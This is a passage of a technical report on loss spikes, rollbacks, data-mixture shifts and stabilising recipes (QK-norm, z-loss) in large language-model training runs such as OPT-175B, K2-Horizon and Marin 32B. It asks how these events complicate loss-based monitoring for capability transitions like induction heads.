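Suppose a team makes 20 such repairs, spaced well apart, in a run of 150,000 steps, and the monitor ignores the 1,000 steps after each. It then ignores 20,000 steps, or 13% of the run. The chance of missing part of a capability transition is higher, because a transition spans many steps. A monitor that misses half of one may not detect it from the rest. At OPT-175B's batch size, induction heads would take about 1,250 steps to form. If a transition of that length begins at a random point, the chance that it overlaps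 an ignored stretch is about 20 × (1,000 + 1,250) / 150,000, or 30%.

Repairs also don't come at random points, because engineers intervene when the run looks unstable. If learning something new sometimes unsettles a model, they will intervene more often at the moments that matter most to the monitor. Whether this happened to OPT-175B is unknown. The team watched the same curves that a monitor would, so they might have cut the learning rate in response to an odd bump before anyone could see how it developed.

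When a real transition coincides with a repair, both lower the loss at once, and the developer cannot tell how much each contributed. If monitoring skips that stretch, the lower loss becomes the new baseline and the gain goes undetected. If monitoring continues, the developer will probably attribute the drop to the repair, since the repair is in the log and could explain it. The rollback also changes the timing. The model may have begun to learn the skill on the branch that the team discarded, and may learn it again more slowly at the lower learning rate, so a warning based on the first attempt would give the wrong date.

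A developer could separate the two causes by continuing from the same checkpoint at the old learning rate and checking whether the loss still drops, but this is usually impossible after a divergence because the run at that rate is the one that failed. The developer could instead copy a checkpoint from a more stable period, make the same cut to the learning rate there and measure the drop. A much larger drop at the time of the repair would be weak evidence of learning, since the cut should lower the loss more in a run near the edge of stability anyway.

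Such experiments would have been hard to fit into the OPT project. According to Teague, the team had no formal process for systematic experiments and made most decisions by debate. Idle machines also cost $2,500 an hour, according to the logbook, so the team had a strong reason to restart the run with whatever repair seemed most likely to work.

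## K2-Horizon: a 2026 model family with every spike counted

The developers of K2-Horizon logged the loss automatically, including during stretches of training they later discarded, and ran the same spike detector over the whole log. Meta's engineers had recorded OPT-175B's training problems largely by hand. The K2-Horizon counts are the fullest evidence so far of how often a large run produces a disturbance that someone monitoring it would have to explain.

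K2-Horizon is a family of six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. The institute launched them in September 2026 with their weights, code and training data, according to *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. The flagship has 375 billion parameters but uses 23 billion of them for any one token. Its pre-training had two phases, of 210,000 and 240,000 steps, with about 34 million tokens per step.

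### How the detector defines a spike

The detector compares the loss at each step with the recent past. It takes the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run, which is 11,000 steps in the four longest runs, and measures how far the loss usually strays from it:

$$z = \frac{L - m}{1.4826\, d}$$

L is the loss at the current step and m is the rolling median. The usual distance d is the median absolute deviation over the window, so the loss was within d of the rolling median on half of the recent steps. If the fluctuations followed a bell curve, multiplying d by 1.4826 would give their standard deviation. The score z therefore measures how far the loss is above its recent level, in units of a typical fluctuation. Medians work well here because a few extreme values in the window hardly change them.

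An episode begins at the first step where z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. A later jump in the loss counts as a new episode.

For example, one spike in the flagship's first phase lasted a single step. The loss rose from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07, a jump of about 15 typical fluctuations, so one fluctuation was about 0.18 / 15 = 0.012. At that point in the run, an episode would have begun at a loss of about 0.95. The 0.0002 drop from the rare skill in the earlier example is about a sixtieth of one fluctuation.

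If z followed a bell curve, it would exceed 5 by chance about once in 3.5 million steps. The accepted trajectories of all six models total 5.45 million steps, so chance would explain one or two of the hundreds of episodes. Real fluctuations may well reach extreme values more often than a bell curve would imply, but most of the episodes are probably genuine disturbances.

The detector never starts an episode for a lasting drop in the loss, because the drop makes z negative. The counts therefore measure disturbances and leave out drops that might indicate learning. The detector is also less sensitive early in a run, because a trailing median lags behind a fast-falling loss, making the usual deviation look larger than it is.

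### The counts

*K2-Horizon* reports these figures for pre-training. The rates per 10,000 steps follow from them.

| Model | Steps | Episodes, accepted trajectory | Per 10,000 steps | Episodes, erased branches | Rollbacks | Share of all episodes in first 40% of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 | 91% |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 3.7 | 106 | 43 | 43% |
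| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 5 | 13 | 52% |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 0.3 | 3 | 5 | 67% |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 4.0 | 184 | 29 | 49% |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 3.0 | 38 | 11 | 62% |

The accepted trajectories contain 977 episodes, of which 154 belong to the flagship, about one every 2,900 steps. The flagship's erased branches contain another 222, so someone with only the loss curve that led to the final model would see 41% of its episodes.

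This gap varies widely between models. The 3.7B model had 225 episodes on its accepted trajectory and only one on an erased branch, because its engineers rolled back just once. It was the most stable run in the family by number of rollbacks, but it had more spikes per step than the 32B model, which needed 13 rollbacks.

The 7B model had the most spikes and the 36B model the fewest, so spikes did not show the simple increase with size that one might have expected from Meta's four models. The flagship's first phase had the highest rate per step, but its rate over both phases was 3.4 per 10,000 steps, slightly below the 7B model's 3.7. The flagship also used more tokens per step, so the difference was larger per trillion tokens, with about 18 episodes for the 7B model on its accepted trajectory and about 10 for the flagship.

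Two pairs of models offer a better comparison, because the models in each pair trained on the same batches at every step. The 3.7B and 36B models also had the same peak learning rate, batch size and weight decay, yet they had 225 and 30 episodes. The 7B and 32B models had 403 and 100, although the 32B model's learning rate was half the 7B model's. So the data alone cannot have caused most of these spikes. It may still have contributed. Anyone can check the public logs to see whether the paired models tended to spike at the same steps.

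The comparison does not show what protected the 36B model. It has more layers than the 3.7B model, and it routes each token through a few of its subnetworks, while the 3.7B model uses all its weights for every token. The detector also measures jumps relative to each run's own noise, so a jump of 0.1 could count as a spike in a quiet run but not in a noisy one.

The flagship's counts also include repeats, because the detector counted a new episode whenever the run resumed and spiked again over the same steps. The run repeated one stretch late in phase 1 dozens of times, so many of the 184 episodes on erased branches are not independent.

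Nor did the team run its regular benchmark tests on the flagship during phase 1. The episodes are therefore disturbances in the loss that nobody has compared with gains in ability. (How far they can serve as a false-alarm rate is the subject of a later section.)

### Short spikes, spread across the run

Half of the flagship's phase-1 episodes on the accepted trajectory lasted four steps or fewer, but the episodes were large. The median episode peaked at a z of about 17, or roughly 0.2 above the baseline if one fluctuation was 0.012, and the largest peaked at a z of about 950.

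*Every FLOP Counts* found that loss spikes of a few steps had minimal impact on Ling's performance, but wide ones sometimes pushed its benchmark results close to random guessing. Recovery from a wide spike could therefore look like a sudden gain in ability, both in the loss and on benchmarks.

Gradient clipping may explain why so many spikes are harmless. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes a 65-billion-parameter predecessor, reports that spikes usually came with large gradient norms. The developers clipped gradients at a norm of 1.0, so the updates at those steps may have been small. The run had many spikes, but only two were major and significantly affected training. The K2-Horizon models were trained with the same clipping limit.

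One wide excursion in the flagship began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still high when the branch ended, 433 steps after the excursion began. The run resumed from step 82,001, and this time the loss showed no excursion over the same steps.

Spikes also continued late into training. In the 3.7B, 7B and 32B models, only slightly more than 40% of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. *K2-V2* reports that the 70-billion-parameter model that preceded this family had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of its run.

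The K2-Horizon team suspects the learning rate is responsible. K2-V2's learning rate fell gradually from early in the run, while five of the six new models stayed at their peak rate throughout pre-training. The sixth, the 0.9B model, did not, and 91% of its episodes came in the first 40% of training. *BioMatrix* provides some support from outside the family, since its learning rate also declined and its spikes came mostly in the early and middle parts of training.

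The evidence is not conclusive. The 0.9B model also had a smaller vocabulary, smaller batches and a shorter run than its siblings. K2-V2 describes flagging individual steps, while K2-Horizon groups them into episodes, so a few long spikes could have counted for more in the older total. The repeated attempts late in phase 1 also lower the flagship's early share.

The flagship's next stage of training, called mid-training, used more carefully selected data and longer texts. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during the first of its four stages and stayed there. The detector found 12 episodes in 57,000 steps, or 2.1 per 10,000, not much below the 3.0 of phase 2. But ten of the 12 had a z between 5.0 and 5.8, so a threshold of 6 would have reduced the rate to 0.35. The spikes were much smaller at the lower learning rate, but how much rarer they were depends on the threshold.

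### Ten steps of warning from the gradient norm

A monitor could more confidently discount a disturbance in the loss if another measurement had predicted a spike. The gradient norm is an obvious candidate because the program already logs it.

The K2-Horizon team modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step, using the gradient norm over the preceding steps. They controlled for the time since the run last spiked or resumed and for the number of recent spikes, because spikes cluster and a run may behave differently just after it resumes. Only the norm over the last ten steps clearly predicted a spike, and the norm 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable. When the logarithm of the norm over the last ten steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2.

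An increase this size in the odds of a spike would make a poor alarm. Phase 1 had 267 spike episodes, counting erased branches, in at least 210,000 steps, so the chance that a spike began at any given step was at most about one in 800. A change of three standard deviations would multiply the odds by 1.9³, or about 7, which still leaves the chance below 1%.

The team does not regard the rise as an independent warning, since it may already be part of the spike. This fits the measurements from Meta's 546-billion-parameter model and the CLIP experiments, where the signs came one to eight steps before the loss spiked. These signs come so late that a developer can learn little from them that would not be clear from the loss a few steps later.

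A fixed ceiling on the gradient norm would also be a problem because, temporary spikes aside, the norm in K2-V2 drifted up until about the middle of the run and then back down. The same reading could therefore be normal in one month and unusual in another.

### The automatic loss monitor

The z-score detector was used to analyse the runs. During training, a simpler program monitored the flagship's loss. Every 30 minutes it applied two tests to the last 35 minutes of values.

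| Test | Consecutive steps | Every loss above | Highest loss above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Notify the engineers |
| Restart | 10 | 0.97 | 1.2 | Resume from a checkpoint before the first flagged step |

Each test requires every loss in the window to be high, which excludes spikes of a step or two, and also requires a high peak, which excludes a loss that is only slightly raised. Neither test would have caught the one-step spike to 1.07, though the z-score detector counted it. K2-V2's developers had used the same design.

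This monitor protects a run from divergence and is not meant to find new abilities. It would also be unlikely to erase one by mistake. For instance, the bump that accompanied induction heads may not have raised the loss at all.

The thresholds are fixed loss values, so they suit only the part of the run they were chosen for. As the loss falls, a spike has to be larger to reach them. A change of data can also push the normal loss above them, as the flagship's second phase would have done.

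### A spike that kept coming back

Near step 199,555, late in phase 1, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Assigning equal probability to all 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary would have given a loss of 12.4, so its predictions had become worse than random.

The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same step. Over ten resumes, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. The loss stayed normal only after a rollback to step 196,000. Four later resumes at step 199,500 also passed this point without spiking, presumably because they started from a new checkpoint that the replay had saved there.

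Spikes soon recurred near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that stretch. The team deliberately set no limit on how often the monitor can return to the same checkpoint, because engineers can use repeated failures at one step to identify a suspect checkpoint.

These forty-odd attempts and the five near step 199,538 might account for about a quarter of phase 1's episodes on erased branches, if every attempt ended in a spike.

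The K2-Horizon team doesn't mention skipping any data, so the replays probably used the same batches each time. If so, the spike went away without a change of data when the team restarted the run from further back, whereas PaLM's spikes went away when Google's engineers changed the data. The earlier restart probably helped because tiny numerical differences between replays have little effect over 38 steps but can add up over 3,500. Both cases fit the earlier conclusion that a spike depends on the combination of the batch and the state of the run.

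The contrast between five spikes in six attempts and none in five is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five passes without a spike probably started from the same checkpoint and so count for little more than one successful deep replay.

In the replay test, recurrence is very weak evidence of learning when the replay starts nearby and uses the same data. Such a replay restores both the state and the batch, so an accident will recur as reliably as a learning event. A loss of 18 is obviously not learning, but a small bump that returned in five of six replays, always within a few steps of the same place, could easily be mistaken for a real feature of the model's development.

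Changing the data, as Google did, should help but may not be enough. The flagship model became unstable at several points over about 1,000 steps, which suggests that many different batches could trigger the instability. Replaying such a stretch from a nearby checkpoint on different data might well produce a new spike. A researcher would then record that the event had recurred and might mistake it for learning.

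Going further back reduces this risk but takes more training steps. The successful replay began about 3,500 steps before the spike, compared with roughly 100 in PaLM. At 3,500 steps per test, checking the 50 false alarms from the earlier example would take 175,000 steps, or 83% of the flagship's first phase. A developer would do better to start with a short replay and go further back only if the event recurs.

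### Changes of data that shift the whole curve

The flagship's average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 between its two phases because of deliberate changes to its training. The team had started the run before all of its data was ready. For phase 2, it raised the share of web text and replaced some source code with synthetic examples of reasoning about code, so that the flagship's overall mixture would match that of the other models. It also discarded the optimizer's state and raised the learning rate from near zero to its old peak over 1,000 steps.

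The figure of 1.10 is the average loss over the first 100 steps of phase 2. During those steps, the learning rate was at most about a tenth of its peak, so the weights hardly changed and the model's abilities stayed essentially the same. Nearly all of the rise from 0.88 on the old mixture must therefore have come from the new text, which was harder to predict.

The loss then fell to 1.01 by step 50,000 and averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps of the phase. By training loss alone, the flagship looked worse at the end of pre-training than about halfway through, 8 trillion tokens earlier. A safety limit based on loss, such as the one Pachocki proposes, would have to specify a fixed text on which to measure the loss.

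An alarm that ignored the boundary between the phases would have counted the 0.22 rise in loss as a spike. With fluctuations of 0.012, the rise has a z of about 18, slightly higher than the median phase-1 spike. Because the loss stayed at its new level, the episode would have lasted about half a window, until the rolling median caught up. The team avoided this by analysing the two phases separately. The monitor's old thresholds would have failed for longer, because the average loss was still above 0.97 at the end of the phase. The alert would have gone off almost continuously, and a single high value could have triggered a restart.

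Downward shifts in the loss are more likely to mislead anyone looking for new abilities. The loss averaged 0.98 at the end of pre-training and 0.81 over the first 100 steps of mid-training. It fell again from 0.65 to 0.51 between the first and second stages of mid-training. Both drops lasted, and either would have looked like a dramatic improvement to someone who didn't know that the data had changed and the texts had become longer. Before mid-training, the team had also averaged the weights of several checkpoints, which has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate.

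As with OPT-175B's repairs, a developer knows the dates of such changes and can tell a monitor to ignore them. The difficulty is that new data can also bring new abilities. K2-V2 solved no problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before its mid-training, and 17.6% of them after a first stage that included worked reasoning. Some of its other scores rose sharply at the start of a stage and then stayed flat, which the developers attribute to a change in the style of its answers rather than to new knowledge. The loss cannot distinguish these cases. (Nor does it register every change in test scores: some K2-Horizon benchmarks fell sharply and recovered with no visible change in the loss.)

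The family offers one way to separate the effects of data from those of learning. The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their loss curves nearly coincided when the team divided each model's loss by its level at the end of the run. A developer could therefore compare a large run with a smaller model that had already trained on the same batches. A shift caused by the data should appear in both curves at the same step, while an accident in the large run should appear only in that run's curve.

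The method has two limits. Nobody knows the final loss during the run, so the developer would have to estimate it or compare only the shapes of the curves. Models of different sizes may also acquire the same skill at different steps, so a difference between the curves could still be either a new ability or a spike.

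## Marin 32B and the recipes that suppress spikes

Better engineering can remove nearly all the loss spikes from a run. Marin 32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, spiked frequently during the first 80,000 steps of its training in 2025. Its developers then added one operation to its attention layers, and the spikes stopped. A monitor would have far fewer disturbances to explain if every developer could do this, but *K2-Horizon* shows that some 2026 runs still have many spikes. Even a run without spikes can have sudden shifts in its loss that are unrelated to a new ability.

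### Eighty thousand steps of spikes

Marin is an open lab that trains on Google's chips, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), and publishes its experiments while they are still running. For its 32-billion-parameter (32B) model, the team scaled up a recipe that had worked for an 8B model. Marin's retrospective reports many more loss spikes in the 32B run than in the 8B run or a trial with a 70B model, so size alone does not explain them.

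When the team posted the loss curve, some outsiders said the run was doomed and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Many of the people the team consulted said that spikes were harmless if the model recovered quickly and stayed on the same trajectory. This seemed right for more than 70,000 steps, until the run hit a spike that Marin called "the Bad Spike" in an earlier note. It was tiny in absolute terms, but the loss never returned to its old level.

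The earlier spikes may have been symptoms of the same weakness, but they would have been a poor warning. K2-Horizon's 3.7B model also spiked often, but its engineers rolled back only once.

The team tried six repairs, the last three of them from the checkpoint at step 80,000:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower the ceiling on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2 (step 56,400) | Spikes continued |
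| Scale down unusually large weight updates (about step 72,200) | Spikes continued, perhaps less severe |
| Skip unusually large updates altogether | Spikes continued |
| Rebuild the optimizer's state | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| Replace AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer | Stable at first, then the loss climbed |
| Add QK-norm to the attention layers | Spikes disappeared |

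A similar cut in the gradient-norm limit had made OPT-175B more stable. Marin's new limit of 0.2 was close to the run's typical gradient norm, so it probably affected many ordinary steps.

The second and third repairs compared the size of each update with the previous 128 and acted on any that exceeded the average by more than two standard deviations. The team chose this test because a jump in update size had preceded every loss spike, much as Wortsman and colleagues had found with CLIP models. The team does not report how often update size jumped without a spike following. If update sizes followed a bell curve, about one in 44 would exceed the limit by chance. The filter would also act on a large update that came from learning something new, so it could slow a capability transition too.

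The Muon attempt initially had a lower loss than the AdamW run, but this was a false sign of progress. According to Marin, the loss was lower because some of the weights were still in a learning-rate warmup. Like a cut in OPT-175B's learning rate, this lowered the loss without adding any new ability.

### Attention logits and QK-norm

Attention is the calculation that lets a language model use information from earlier tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query q of token i with the key k of each earlier token j to get an attention logit:

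$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here d is the number of entries in each query or key. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the values.

*IMU-1* (2026), a paper on small language models, explains that queries and keys can grow without limit during training. If both double in length, the logits quadruple. Two tokens whose logits differed by 2 then differ by 8, so the ratio of their weights rises from about 7:1 to about 3,000:1. When one token has nearly all the weight, a modest change in the network can abruptly shift that weight to another token.

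QK-norm prevents this by rescaling every query and key to a fixed length before the comparison. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), which studies attention failures at low numerical precision, gives the formula for a query as

$$\hat{q} = \frac{q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} q_c^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

and treats keys the same way. The constant ε only prevents division by zero. Each rescaled vector has a length of about √d, so no logit can exceed √d, which is about 11.3 for Marin's vectors of 128 entries. IMU-1's version also multiplies the result by a learned number, so training can move this limit.

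Another remedy, QK-Clip, intervenes only when an attention logit exceeds a threshold. According to *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), growing attention logits can destabilize training with Muon, which motivated QK-Clip. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a threshold of 100 for its Kimi K2 model.

Large attention logits do not always indicate trouble. The MUON-RT experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model whose largest logit was already about 4,800. Logits exceeded 100 in 26 to 28 of its attention heads, the components that each compute their own set of attention weights. The largest logit hardly changed during further training, and with the paper's own optimizer, clipping made the results worse. An alarm with a fixed limit of 100 would have gone off for a healthy model.

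### Changing the model in the middle of the run

Marin's team added QK-norm at step 80,000 and kept the existing weights. The loss jumped because the change altered the model's calculations. The retrospective says it recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps at Marin's batch size, while the earlier note says 6.5 billion, or roughly 200 steps.

Either way, the loss recovered during the 1,000-step warmup that followed the change. It briefly fell below its old level, which the earlier note attributes to the warmup, and then settled at a slightly better one. Anyone monitoring the loss without knowing about the change that ended the spikes would have seen a steep fall and a small lasting gain, and could have mistaken them for a capability transition. The model was learning during those steps, but its attention layers mainly had to learn to work as before with rescaled queries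 and keys.

This was a before-and-after comparison on a single run, and the warmup could have contributed to the improvement. But the spikes did not return during the next 80,000 steps, whereas rebuilding the optimizer state had helped for only a few thousand, so QK-norm was probably responsible for most of the improvement. QK-norm may not always be necessary, since the Llama 3 team seems to have trained much larger models without it, according to the retrospective.

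### Output logits and z-loss

A language model also computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary when it predicts the next one. These output logits z determine the probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

Adding 100 to every output logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The ordinary loss therefore does nothing to stop all the logits from drifting upwards or downwards together. The PaLM team introduced a penalty called z-loss to keep them near zero, which Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* explains in these terms:

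$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \alpha\,(\log Z)^2$$

With α set to 0.0001, as in Marin's run, the penalty is 0.01 when log Z is 10 and 1 when it is 100. Developers need to log the penalty separately, because a change in it would otherwise look like a change in prediction quality.

Marin needed z-loss for its 8B model because the loss began to rise late in training, even though the learning rate was low. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, a note on that run, attributes this to an interaction between the low learning rate and the very large weights of the output layer, and reports that z-loss stopped the rise. The 32B model used z-loss from the start and still spiked, so controlling the output logits does not replace controlling the attention logits.

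### Runs that look healthy and then fail

Models with QK-norm can still fail during training. In October 2026, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* covered models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all with QK-norm, and examined delayed failures at 28 million and 404 million. Two of the 404M runs had almost the same loss for most of training. Then the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving, and its held-out loss rose steadily without recovering.

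The researchers trace the problem to Adam and to rounding. For each prediction, the gradients with respect to the output logits sum to zero across the vocabulary, because the predicted and target probabilities each sum to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the output layer's weights across the vocabulary unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, which differs greatly between common and rare tokens, so its updates don't cancel and the average logit drifts.

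The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but the 16-bit format BF16 keeps only about eight significant binary digits. That is enough to distinguish logits of 2.0 and 2.2. Near 100, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so logits of 102.0 and 102.2 both become 102.0 and the model gives the two tokens the same probability.

To measure this quantization error, the researchers computed the same logits in BF16 and in 32-bit arithmetic and took the typical difference. They then trained 28M models on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered the best use of computing power for that size, at three levels of precision:

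| Precision of the output layer | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights and calculations in BF16 | Earliest failure |
| 32-bit weights, calculations in BF16 | Later failure |
| Everything in 32 bits | Stable in all five repetitions |

The quantization error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but without causing failures, which is good evidence that rounding turned the drift into a failure. In a separate comparison at the middle precision, three methods each prevented the failures and kept the error small: z-loss, re-centring the output weights after every step, and training the output layer with gradient descent and momentum instead of Adam.

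Quantization error could be useful for a monitor to measure, because it points to a particular fault. If the loss rises while this error is growing rapidly, new learning is probably not the cause. But the researchers raised the learning rates to make small models fail, and they acknowledge that the results may not apply to spikes in larger ones. They also trained these models without weight decay, which is commonly used and delays such failures.

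A delayed failure should not set off an alarm designed to detect lasting drops in the loss. It could still cause a missed signal, since a gain in one skill would be hard to see while the overall loss was climbing. Because failures can be delayed, a smooth loss curve does not prove that the run is healthy.

### "No irrecoverable spikes" and "no spikes"

Developers' claims about stable training can sound stronger than they are. According to the online text *Foundation Model Engineering*, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks over 14.8 trillion tokens. That would be impressive, but it doesn't show how many spikes the run recovered from. Marin's first 70,000 steps could also be described as having no irrecoverable spikes and no rollbacks.

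The success also didn't carry over to the next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "notable instability challenges" in two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. Rollbacks stopped the spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek's engineers had already normalized the queries and keys, so runaway attention logits probably weren't the cause. They found that spikes were consistently tied to extreme values in the expert layers, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, and that the routing itself seemed to make these values more extreme.

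DeepSeek used two remedies. One limits the size of certain numbers inside the experts. The other, called anticipatory routing, chooses the experts for each token using slightly older weights than the rest of the model uses. Because anticipatory routing adds about 20% to training time, the program turns it on only when it detects a spike. The program then returns to a slightly earlier point in training, uses anticipatory routing for a while, and switches back to normal routing. DeepSeek reports that this adds a negligible amount to total training time, but it can't fully explain why either remedy works.

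The arrangement would remove many spikes from the accepted trajectory, but live monitoring would still pick them up, along with the rollback and the temporary change of method. The program would also erase any real learning event that looked enough like a spike to trigger the detector.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single isolated spike in the whole run. It publishes the loss at every step except the initial ones, without smoothing, which could have hidden brief spikes. Even so, the count is not comparable with K2-Horizon's, whose detector flagged jumps as small as about 0.06.

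*Every FLOP Counts* reports only that Ling's developers saw no wide spikes after adding their fixes. Wide spikes had sometimes ruined benchmark results. They can also upset the balance of work between a model's experts, and the imbalance then tends to grow. Besides skipping the update and retrying the data later, the program briefly lowers the learning rate if a spike persists. The developers also normalized the weights of the output layer. They write that eliminating spikes completely is difficult, so narrow ones probably remained.

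### Checkpoints from two long spikes

Long spikes are a more serious problem than short ones for anyone who tests checkpoints, because the recovery can look like a new ability. *LLM360 K2*, on K2-Horizon's 65-billion-parameter predecessor, offers one explanation for the damage they do. Gradient clipping seemed to make most spikes harmless, but in spikes of more than 100 steps, some gradients were small enough to avoid being clipped. The team called long spikes "destructive" in its evaluation and rolled training back to an earlier checkpoint after both major ones.

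It also saved and released checkpoints from both. According to LLM360's model card, the first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The team restarted from checkpoint 160, and the loss returned to normal. A second spike began at checkpoint 186 and lasted about eight checkpoints. If the team kept to its usual interval of about 930 steps, the first spike lasted about 32,000 steps, or 9% of the main stage of training.

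Each damaged checkpoint has a normal counterpart from the same point in training, so researchers can test both branches for the same skills, a comparison that PaLM's replays lacked. They could learn which abilities disappear first during a long spike, whether any survive, and whether a partial recovery would look like progress on a benchmark used as an alarm. Around checkpoints 186 to 194, they may have two damaged versions to compare with a normal one.

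The checkpoints are less suited to studying short transitions. They are about 3.9 billion tokens apart, while induction heads took about 2.5 billion tokens to form, so a similar event could begin and end between two checkpoints. The first spike also started after more than 600 billion tokens, when the model had probably already acquired most basic language skills.

### Disturbances that remain without spikes

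The recipes are good at removing spikes in which the loss rises and soon falls back, but these were already the easiest disturbances to tell apart from learning. Lasting shifts in the loss are harder to interpret, and they can occur even after a run's spikes have stopped.

Marin 32B's training loss jumped to a different level near step 190,000 and stayed there, about 110,000 steps after the team adopted QK-norm. The team was lowering the learning rate for the final stage at the time, but had not changed the data mixture at that point. The held-out loss did not move.

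The team suspected the order of the data. To shuffle N items, the program sent item x to position

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

where a and b are fixed numbers and a shares no factor with N. This uses every item exactly once, but it can mix them badly. For example, with a million items and a equal to 3, neighbouring items end up only three places apart, so long stretches of similar text stay together. The loss can then shift when one stretch gives way to another. If the next stretch had been easier to predict, the loss would have fallen and might have looked like a breakthrough.

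The team went back to step 160,000, changed the shuffling method and some of the data, and repeated all 32,000 steps of the final stage. The shift did not recur. The rerun was in effect a replay test that took a lot of compute, although the held-out loss had already provided evidence that the data caused the shift.

That stage had another problem, which held-out loss would not have explained. The training data accidentally included questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, yet the model scored about 22 points below the weakest of the comparison models. The leaked questions were in a different format from the standard test, and the model did much better when the test used a format similar to theirs. After the team repeated the stage with cleaner data, the score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. A monitor that compared the two versions would have recorded a large gain in mathematical ability,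 though part of that gain may have come from the change in format.

Routine changes to the training data can also lower the loss. During Ling's training, the developers repeatedly increased the share of high-quality text and removed samples whose loss was not falling. If 1% of the tokens have a loss 3 above the average, removing them immediately lowers the average by about 0.03 without any change to the model. Moving Ling between types of chips also changed how its loss converged, until the engineers found small differences in the software. QK-norm and z-loss don't address either problem.

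## Learning events that did show in the loss: induction heads, syntax and grokking

Data, settings and software explain most of the lasting shifts in the runs described so far, but a loss curve can also bend because the model has learned something. The best evidence comes from induction heads, which form early in the training of language models, and from the grammar learned by the language model BERT. In both cases, the loss fell unusually fast for a short period as the model learned. In small networks trained on arithmetic, the loss can instead spike at about the time they start to generalize. Researchers in 2026 traced those spikes to a rounding error that is unlikely to cause visible spikes in large language models.

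### How induction heads work

To see how induction heads continue an earlier pattern, suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "sat":

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each token. The first "sat" now carries the information that it followed "cat".
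2. At the second "cat", the induction head, in a later layer, searches for a token that followed "cat" before. It finds "sat".
3. The induction head raises the output logit of "sat", which makes "sat" a more probable continuation.

The rule works for any two tokens, so the model doesn't need to have memorized anything about cats. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens twice and checking which heads follow the rule the second time. An ordinary network with one layer cannot form induction heads, because they need the output of a head in an earlier layer.

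Induction heads are one way for a model to learn from context, which should make later tokens in a text easier to predict than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues measure this with an in-context learning score:

$$S = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of many texts. In models with more than one layer, S was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training and reached about 0.4 by 5 billion. It stayed there for the rest of training in both small and large models.

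Induction heads formed at the same time as a bump in the loss curve, a short period when improvement sped up. During the rest of training, the rate of improvement slowed steadily.

The change was large enough to see in the loss because so much text repeats itself. S rose by roughly 0.25, so the loss fell by about that much more late in a text than near the start. The rare skill in the earlier example lowered the average loss by only 0.0002.

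### Evidence that the heads cause the improvement

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, from one-layer networks to what they call full-scale language models. No scheduled change in the learning rate, warmup or weight decay coincided with the bump, so the main cause of misleading drops in OPT-175B's loss can't explain it. Some of the small models showed the same change when the team trained them on a different dataset.

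The team then altered the attention layers to make induction easier. In the altered models, each attention key mixes information from two neighbouring tokens:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}$$

The model learns α separately for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. Because a key can now include the previous token, a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without it. An unrelated instability would be very unlikely to have shifted in the same way.

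The most direct evidence that induction heads account for in-context learning comes from removing heads from small models at test time. In models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with the usual additional layers, removing them also reduced it, but the evidence that they account for most of it is weaker.

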